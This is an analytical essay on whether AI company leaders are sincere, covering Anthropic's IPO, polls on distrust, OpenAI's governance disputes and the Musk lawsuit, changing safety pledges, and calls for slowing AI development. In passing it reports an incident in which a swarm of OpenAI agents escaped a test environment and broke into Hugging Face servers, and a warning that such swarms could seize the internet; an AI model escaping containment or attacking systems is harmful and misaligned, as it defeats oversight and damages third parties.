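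News reports give different values for Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) puts the company at $1.5 trillion at the offering price of $83. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, puts it at $1.3 trillion at the higher price of $97. The two figures must be based on different share counts, and the lower one probably leaves out some shares that employees and lenders have a right to receive. Using the share count behind the $1.5 trillion figure, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion when trading closed that day.

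These share sales came in the same months as some of the industry's most serious warnings. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its filing. OpenAI submitted its own that month, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion on the stock market, according to CBS News. In mid-September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for new rules, and Olson reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google all endorsed a potential pause in AI development that weekend. Six weeks later, Anthropic filed publicly for its share sale and named all seven co-founders among the selling shareholders. Olson compares issuing dire warnings while raising money to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, meeting stock analysts.

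Someone could honestly believe both that AI might kill people and that shares in an AI company are worth buying, because a technology powerful enough to be very dangerous would probably also be very valuable. But the combination looks suspicious, and the cynical reading is that leaders exaggerate the danger so that investors will think the product is powerful.

If Anthropic were warning about AI to sell shares, we would expect the danger to feature prominently in the document it wrote for investors. But Mowshowitz says the filing mentions existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, only briefly, and plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. Stock markets around the world also fell on the Monday after the four companies endorsed a pause. Both facts count against the theory that the warnings are a sales pitch. Mowshowitz's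 reading does support a different complaint, that Anthropic describes the danger more calmly to investors than to everyone else. Legal drafting conventions could explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

The founders' pledge to donate 80% of their wealth is mostly talk until they carry it out. According to Lichtenberg, 4.6 million of the shares listed under Dario Amodei's name are already in donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity. He no longer owns those shares, which were worth about $450 million at $97 a share and made up about 2% of his listed total. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $82 billion at the same price, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. This diluted every shareholder's stake, including the founders', so it is more than a promise. How much the fund reveals about their motives depends on who controls it and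 what it pays for.

Anthropic's founders could give away their fortunes and keep their majority in most shareholder votes, because the special share that carries it has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's filing. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. Yet TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports that about 70% of young adults in a CNBC and Generation Lab survey distrusted him to act responsibly on AI. About the same share distrusted Musk, and 75% distrusted Amodei. Most people probably don't know what each leader owns. Their trust seems to be affected more by the idea that AI leaders are rich and want to get richer than by any one leader's finances.

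### Other explanations

People may also distrust AI leaders for reasons that have little to do with the leaders' motives. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* attributes the backlash against AI to worries that it will take jobs, raise electricity bills, harm the environment and further enrich the wealthy. Someone with these worries might tell a pollster that they don't trust Altman without having thought much about his motives.

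Fear for jobs is the most obvious possible reason. TechRadar treats it as the reason for young people's distrust, because 45% of those in the CNBC survey expected AI to hurt their careers and only 10% expected it to help. But the survey did not show that the worried people were the distrustful ones. Even if everyone who expected harm to their career also distrusted Amodei, at least 30% of respondents would have distrusted him without expecting such harm. Worry about one's own career therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though some of these respondents may have feared for other people's jobs.

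A YouGov poll for The Economist links job worries to attitudes about AI, not about its leaders. Among people who were very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on, 74% were pessimistic about its long-term effects on society, compared with 35% of those who were not worried at all.

Many people also expect the gains from AI to go to someone else. In the same poll, 64% thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone, and only 8% thought it very likely. Just Capital's *The American Public, Investors, and Corporate Leaders Disagree* found that 63% of the public wanted companies to reinvest the extra profits from AI in workers. Corporate leaders prioritized research and development (72%) and shareholder returns (54%).

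The belief that the rich will take the gains from AI is hard to separate from doubt about motives, because people who hold it for different reasons would give the same answer in a poll. One person might hold it because she thinks AI's leaders are greedy. Another might think the leaders mean well but that tax law and bargaining power will decide who gets the money. A third might start from the unequal result and conclude that the leaders must have wanted it.

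Young adults' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has fallen sharply, and fear for jobs fits that fall better than resentment of the rich does. 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs they rely on, and they worried about this more than older people did. If they had lost trust mainly because they expected the rich to take the gains, they should also be especially doubtful that AI will benefit everyone. But 45% of them thought broad gains at least somewhat likely in YouGov's poll, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over.

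Memories of social media could also contribute to the doubt. Mark Zuckerberg spent years saying that Facebook existed to connect people, and a parent who blames Instagram for her daughter's anxiety has reason to doubt the next technology company that claims a noble purpose. Gallup's finding that confidence in large technology companies has fallen since 2020 is consistent with this. But in the CNBC survey, about 70% of young people distrusted Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook and Instagram, slightly fewer than distrusted Amodei, who has never run a social network. This is evidence against social media being the main cause, although young people may have been applying what they had learned from it to every technology boss on the list.

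Dislike of billionaires probably explains some of the reaction to Musk. Slingshot Strategies found that people's views of his chatbot, Grok, depended less on the product than on what they already thought of him. But some people liked the chatbot because they liked Musk, so the reaction is not simply hostility to wealth. Such hostility also doesn't easily explain the praise for Anthropic's refusal, though respondents may not have known how rich its founders were.

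None of these surveys separates doubt about motives from the rival explanations. They mostly measure job worries in one sample and trust in leaders in another, and even a poll that measured both in the same people would show only that the two are correlated. Researchers could separate these explanations with an experiment that describes an invented AI company to several thousand people and randomly varies whether its chief executive owns shares, whether he has made a major sacrifice for safety, how rich he is, and whether the product is likely to replace workers. They could then ask separately whether people think he is sincere and whether they trust him with AI. If the sacrifice made him seem more sincere but did not increase trust among people who expected to lose their jobs, proof of good motives would do little to win those people over.

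## What have the companies done when their stated purpose and their interests conflicted?

Almost any leader will claim good intentions, so a company's conduct is better evidence of its motives, especially when it would lose money, control or its competitive position by keeping a promise. OpenAI has the longest record. It made its most ambitious promises before it had anything to sell, and by the spring of 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion.

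### OpenAI's promise and its first investors

In December 2015, OpenAI introduced itself as a nonprofit research company that would try to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its funders, including Altman and Musk, had committed $1 billion. The founders thought the world would need a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests, and they hoped OpenAI would become that laboratory.

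OpenAI's openness didn't last, and at least one founder never expected it to. In January 2016, three weeks after the company was announced, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and others that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as AI became more powerful, and that sharing was useful in the meantime for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 while defending itself against Musk. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited competition and safety as reasons for not explaining how it had built the model. Someone worried about dangerous AI may well think secrecy is the responsible choice, but readers of the 2015 announcement couldn't have known that the openness was provisional.

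In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm because it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and any return above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. The nonprofit's board kept control, and only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

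Private records support OpenAI's explanation that it needed capital. In 2017 Greg Brockman, a co-founder who is now OpenAI's president, took notes on the founders' discussions, and OpenAI published long passages from the notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). The founders doubted that a nonprofit could raise the billions they needed, and according to OpenAI, Musk thought they had no chance without that much money. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the founders had known from the start that AGI would be expensive, but had thought donations would cover it.

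The cap did limit investors' returns, but loosely. Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could take out $1 billion before the charity received anything from that stake.

### The board that dismissed Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board used its control to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to take him back.

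After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft, the company's main investor, offered to hire him and everyone who worked for him, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. In a letter to California's attorney general, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen argued that the employees had a financial reason as well as loyalty, because the dismissal had put a planned sale of their shares at risk. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left the board. OpenAI then gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the new board.

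The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not out of concern about product safety or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the old board had been entitled to dismiss him but had acted hastily and without giving him a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

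Two of the people who dismissed Altman explained their reasons under oath in 2026 (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, cited a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than any single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He later signed the letter supporting Altman's return, he said, to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

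Sutskever's reason is serious, because a nonprofit that controls a company with no staff can't do much for humanity. A director who cared only about the mission might also have taken Altman back. But if so, the board had less power over the chief executive than it seemed to have in 2019. It could dismiss him only if the staff and the main investor accepted the decision, and many of them stood to lose money if he left.

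### Computing power for safety research

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the safety of AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team for this work, called Superalignment. The wording limited the commitment, because OpenAI was quickly buying more computing power and 20% of its 2023 supply would soon be a much smaller share of the total.

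Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), Leike said he left because OpenAI had starved the team of resources and failed to honour the pledge. Altman publicly agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The company said it was spreading the safety work across its research groups. It didn't publish figures for the computing power the team had received, which would have been the simplest way to answer Leike.

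Weeks later, Altman announced that he would lead a new Safety and Security Committee (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). In September 2024, OpenAI also created a mission alignment team to promote its stated purpose. It dissolved that team in early 2026 and moved its seven members to other work, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Companies often reorganise, and the research may have continued elsewhere. The 20% pledge is a stronger test because it specified an amount, and the person in charge of spending the resources said that OpenAI hadn't delivered them.

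### The exit agreements

In the same month, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were most of their wealth. The agreement also barred those who signed from saying that it existed.

Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published company papers he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares back. He may have signed them without reading them closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he was lying. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise.

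The practice benefited OpenAI and harmed the public, regardless of who knew about it, because former employees were among the few outsiders who could tell whether the company was keeping its safety promises. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of frontier AI companies, several of them anonymous, published an open letter asking the companies not to make or enforce agreements that stop people from criticising them over risks. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted the letter.

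### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would own part of but no longer control. It again cited the need for capital, which soon became more pressing because part of a $40 billion funding round in 2025 depended on completing the change.

Former employees objected in a court brief and then, as Fortune reported, in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's legal duty to favour the public over investors was the reason for the structure, and that the company shouldn't be able to drop it because investors found it inconvenient. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

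The final terms of October 2025 preserved some of the 2019 promise. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove every director of the business. Delaware's attorney general also required the directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. On other matters they may weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, whereas in 2019 the mission always came first. Not For Private Gain had complained during the negotiations that OpenAI never said the new company's directors would owe their first duty to the mission.

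The Foundation's control also depends on its directors being willing to overrule the business. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of them also sat on the business's board, though OpenAI said one more would leave that board within a year.

OpenAI made an equally large financial change when it removed the cap on investors' returns and gave its charity, the OpenAI Foundation, 26% of the business. Microsoft received 27%, and employees and other investors received 47%. Whether the Foundation gained depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. If the capped claims of all the investors and employees had added up to $1 trillion, and the Foundation would have received everything above that, then the new arrangement would leave it better off if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion and worse off if OpenAI is worth more.

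| OpenAI's eventual value | Charity's share with the caps | Charity's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $850 billion | nothing | about $220 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | about $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The $1 trillion figure is invented, and the table leaves out a warrant that gives the Foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. But the result doesn't depend on that figure. The charity does better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse if it is enormously successful. In 2019, OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. If that happens, the restructuring will have moved a great deal of money from the charity to shareholders.

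OpenAI could reply that without ordinary shares it would never have raised enough money to succeed on that scale. That may be true, and a smaller share of a much more valuable company can be worth more. But OpenAI, its investors and its employees also stood to gain from this argument.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping them. The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's for-profit arm to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

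According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this. They said he sued because he couldn't have control, and that he wanted to damage a competitor of xAI.

Brockman's private journal from 2017 is the most direct evidence of motive in the case. That August, while considering a for-profit company, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" His stake is now worth close to $30 billion, though he invested no money to get it. Local News Matters reported that Molo asked whether he had given back the extra $29 billion, and Brockman eventually conceded that he hadn't. He said a billion dollars would have made the hard work feel worthwhile.

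Brockman's entries from November 2017 are harder to interpret. He wrote that he and Sutskever couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, cited this passage in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she also cited a September 2017 email in which board member Shivon Zilis told Musk that Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit structure.

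Musk's lawyers treated Brockman's journal as a confession. OpenAI says that Musk was then demanding a commitment to the nonprofit, and that Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might break. The longer passages partly support this, since Brockman also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. But he predicted that Musk's story would "correctly" be that they hadn't been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit, and OpenAI's explanation accounts less well for the word "correctly". Brockman seems to have wanted a fortune and worried about behaving honestly in the same few months.

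Musk's motives looked no purer. According to OpenAI, he said in 2017 that he needed and deserved a majority of the shares, wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, and needed full control. Altman testified that when the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. According to notes from a call in September 2017, Musk agreed to move to some kind of for-profit company and added that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground".

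OpenAI chose which of these notes to publish, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Sutskever, who has left OpenAI, testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "felt aggressive". PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* describes emails in which Sutskever told Musk what would be needed to stop him from controlling any AGI they built. Musk replied that they could either go off on their own or stay a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding them until they committed to staying.

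Wanting control doesn't prove bad faith either. Altman testified that Musk trusted only himself to make decisions that weren't obvious to others, and someone like that could sincerely believe that humanity would be safest with him in charge. Musk's expert witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, told the court that the race to build AGI creates enormous financial incentives that may make safety a secondary concern. On cross-examination, he agreed that those incentives would apply to Musk too if Tesla was also developing AGI.

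Altman testified that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in video testimony that Altman had undermined her and didn't always tell the truth, and that Musk had created chaos among the executives. Former colleagues often have grudges, but Toner, Sutskever and Murati worked with Altman in different roles, and all three questioned his candour. Their accounts are evidence about his integrity as an executive, and only indirectly about why he builds AI.

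On May 18, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted their advisory finding and dismissed the case. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, nevertheless said that they had found Musk's claims to be "stories, not facts". Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, more accurately call the core question unanswered. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

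### Three dismissed safety researchers

About four months after the verdict, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

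OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. OpenAI denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

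The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter they published together, they say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also deny leaking to the press concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its newest model, and fear that the company will use their dismissal to justify giving outside evaluators less access.

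Wang says the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never completed her request to remove it. Both sides seem to agree that she had the access, but her explanation doesn't establish whether she misused it.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak might have broken a confidentiality rule while telling METR something it needed to know, and OpenAI might have enforced the rule more harshly because the disclosure embarrassed it. To find out, an outsider would need to see what the three shared and how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules.

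In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He says the company told him he was fired rather than warned because of a memo he had written about its poor security. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn* (2024) treats this as retaliation against a whistleblower. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Two disputed cases don't prove a policy, but they can be enough to make employees more cautious about what they tell outsiders.

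### Anthropic's changing pledges

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and presented their company as the more careful one. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up AI progress. It also wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it.

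Delaying Claude's release probably cost Anthropic a lot of money. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, gained a hundred million users within months, and became the company most people associate with AI. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to give up a commercial advantage at the time. It is weaker evidence about their later decisions, because in 2022 nobody knew how valuable a chatbot would be, and Anthropic had far fewer investors to answer to.

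Anthropic's restraint faded as it grew. In a fundraising document that reached the press in April 2023, it told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and advertised that the largest version beat competing models on most common tests. Some people in AI safety said they had understood from Anthropic's leaders that it wouldn't push the frontier forward. No public document contained that promise. But its leaders had given a reason not to accelerate the AI race, and their company is now one of the leaders in it.

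In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic pledged to match the protections on its models to their level of danger, and to pause training if the models outgrew its safeguards. It has loosened the policy more than once. In May 2025, about a week before it released the first model to need its third level of protection, it narrowed that level to exclude model theft by sophisticated insiders.

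Anthropic made the larger change in version 3.0, in February 2026, when it gave up the general promise to pause on its own. It said that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

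The argument may be right, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had rivals. Anthropic had hoped that governments and competitors would adopt similar rules, but they had not, and a pause would now cost it far more. A sincere company could give the lack of similar rules as its reason, but the higher cost alone would be enough for an insincere one. Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing the change openly, but it weakened its pledge at the point when people would have most wanted to rely on it.

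Anthropic has also made sacrifices since becoming large. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, and Dario Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. The decision fits his long-held view that democracies should stay ahead of China in AI, but it also pleased many American politicians and hurt possible competitors. Anthropic took a greater risk when it refused to drop two restrictions on military use, because this set it against its own government and led the Pentagon to blacklist it.

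### Google, Meta and xAI

Google made its clearest pledge in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In its AI principles, the company listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. It let the Maven contract lapse. Later that year it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required certifications, so it may not have given up much.

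Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The company still promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Some people who agreed with the original pledge changed their minds about weapons after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Google's leaders may have done so too. But by 2025 military AI was also a growing business, and Google's competitors were already in it.

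Meta changed its position on open weights, the release of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models were necessary for a good future with AI. He was also frank about Meta's interest. He said that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving them away wouldn't undercut its revenue as it would a competitor's, and that doing so would keep Meta from depending on other companies' technology. Releasing the weights therefore cost Meta little beyond the large expense of training the models.

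A year after his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without the weights, and said it hoped to open future versions. The change is consistent with Zuckerberg's statement, made before the 2024 essay, that Meta might stop opening its models if one became too dangerous to release, but Meta may also have wanted to avoid sharing the model with its competitors.

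xAI gave up its pledge more quietly. Musk's lawyers registered it in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the public benefit corporation. State records show that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, without a public announcement. By then Musk had already filed his first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission for profit. Nevada demands little of benefit corporations, so xAI may have gained little freedom by dropping the status, but for the same reason it would have lost little by keeping it.

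Musk donated $38 million to OpenAI and got no shares in return, which was a real sacrifice, though a tiny part of his wealth. He stopped giving when his co-founders wouldn't let him run the organisation. The donations are good evidence that he cared what happened to AI, but they can't show whether he cared more about its safety or about who controlled it.

### Why the record can't settle private motives

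Nearly all of these changes gave the company more money, speed or freedom. If the companies had only been learning from experience, we would expect more of the changes to go against their interests. OpenAI's main concessions came after outsiders found out or could intervene. It released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements after Piper's articles, and it kept nonprofit control after talks with two attorneys general. This record is a good reason not to rely on a voluntary pledge once it conflicts with the company's interests. It is much weaker evidence that the leaders lied, because a sincere leader who feared losing to a less careful rival might drop the same promises and give the same explanation.

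Even private documents may not settle what a leader's motives were. A lawsuit made public entries from Brockman's journal that give an unusually close view of his thinking as he was deciding. People who have read them still disagree about whether he was scheming or trying to stay honest. Nobody has published comparable notes from Anthropic's founders or the executives who rewrote Google's principles, so OpenAI's leaders may look more self-interested than the others partly because we have seen more of what they wrote.

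## When AI leaders ask to be regulated, are they sincere?

A company can gain from a rule that restricts it if the rule hurts its rivals more or prevents a harsher one. So a chief executive who wants the government to be able to block his own products may be serving his own interest, even though he seems to be arguing against it, like the convicted criminal who argued for stronger courts in the 1966 experiment. When the leaders of four large AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, people in government and the industry disagreed about whether the leaders were making a sacrifice or seeking an advantage.

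### From a staff petition to the chief executives

The campaign began in July 2026, when staff at several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together, though they did not ask anyone to do so yet.

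More than 1,200 people had signed the petition by July 29, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. An early count, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, using LinkedIn to estimate workforce sizes. The petition is good evidence that the worry went beyond a few chief executives, but it doesn't show that most employees shared it.

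The petition appeared soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In early September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI. On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly.

His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective, and a more capable swarm with the same flaws could do far more damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of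 stronger ones. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Huamani and Chan (2026) explain in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that he ranked these agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow uses such as building biological weapons would be the easiest, followed by shared testing before release and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A full pause would be the hardest.

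*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the endorsements came within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace frontier development, and he promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them specified how fast development should go. Altman later said that progress would still be rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", a standard that a company could meet by delaying for a week.

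Other leaders disagreed. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg thought each company should make its own models safe and already had the incentive to. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips AI developers use, said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed.

The proposals became more specific on November 30. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested mandatory risk assessments and audits, a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a new model to develop the next one, and government authority to block training or releases. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and a requirement that companies prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

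### What the companies might gain

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each established firm but cost each customer only a few dollars, so the firms lobby hard while the customers barely notice. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules are shaped to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public.

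Rules can have this effect without banning newcomers. Suppose audits and paperwork cost every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend 50%. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made this objection to Amodei's November proposals. He said large companies could absorb the fixed costs, but the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

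A slowdown could also protect the leaders from each other. Olson reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly pointed out that a deal among the frontier companies could freeze their lead in place. The effect would depend on the rule. For example, the leading company might produce a new generation of models every six months, with a rival four months behind. If both must wait three more months per generation, the rival stays four months behind, but its gap shrinks from two thirds of a generation to less than half because each generation now takes nine months. A rule that applied only above a certain level of capability would let the rival catch up further, because the leader would reach that level first.

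Musk's conduct in 2023 shows why people suspect such proposals. In March, the same month his lawyers registered xAI, he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had warned about AI for years and may have been sincere, but a pause would also have given his new company time to catch up.

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how moral and commercial interests can support the same rule. Laws in parts of the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the legal shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, so the bootleggers didn't have to make a case themselves. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI, casting sincere safety advocates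 as the Baptists and chief executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. His firm invests in AI start-ups, so he had a commercial interest in less regulation.

Yandle's story leaves open whether the Baptists were right about drinking, but it gives a reason to look closely at how a rule works. Bootleggers want shops closed on Sundays but have no interest in catching people who sell illegally. Similarly, an AI company that wanted only protection from competition would favour expensive paperwork over a regulator with the power to stop its best model. The comparison is imperfect because a company like Anthropic may be both Baptist and bootlegger, believing in a rule that it also profits from.

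### Are the warnings advertising?

The charge that AI companies use warnings as marketing is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that generated text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. The decision drew wide press coverage. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's caution may have been sincere, but withholding the model also promoted it as something remarkable.

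Quartz similarly thought that Amodei's long January 2026 essay on AI's dangers also read as "a positioning statement". The essay refers 12 times to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which could frighten readers or make them want to buy access to it.

Marketing is a less convincing explanation for the September warnings. Amodei's main example was the attack on Hugging Face, and he admitted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. This would hardly reassure businesses deciding whether to give AI agents access to their computers.

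A reputation for dangerous capability can also cost a company sales. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. Amodei might have accepted those costs to make Anthropic look important, but a company that mainly wanted publicity could have boasted about curing diseases instead.

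### Why not slow down alone?

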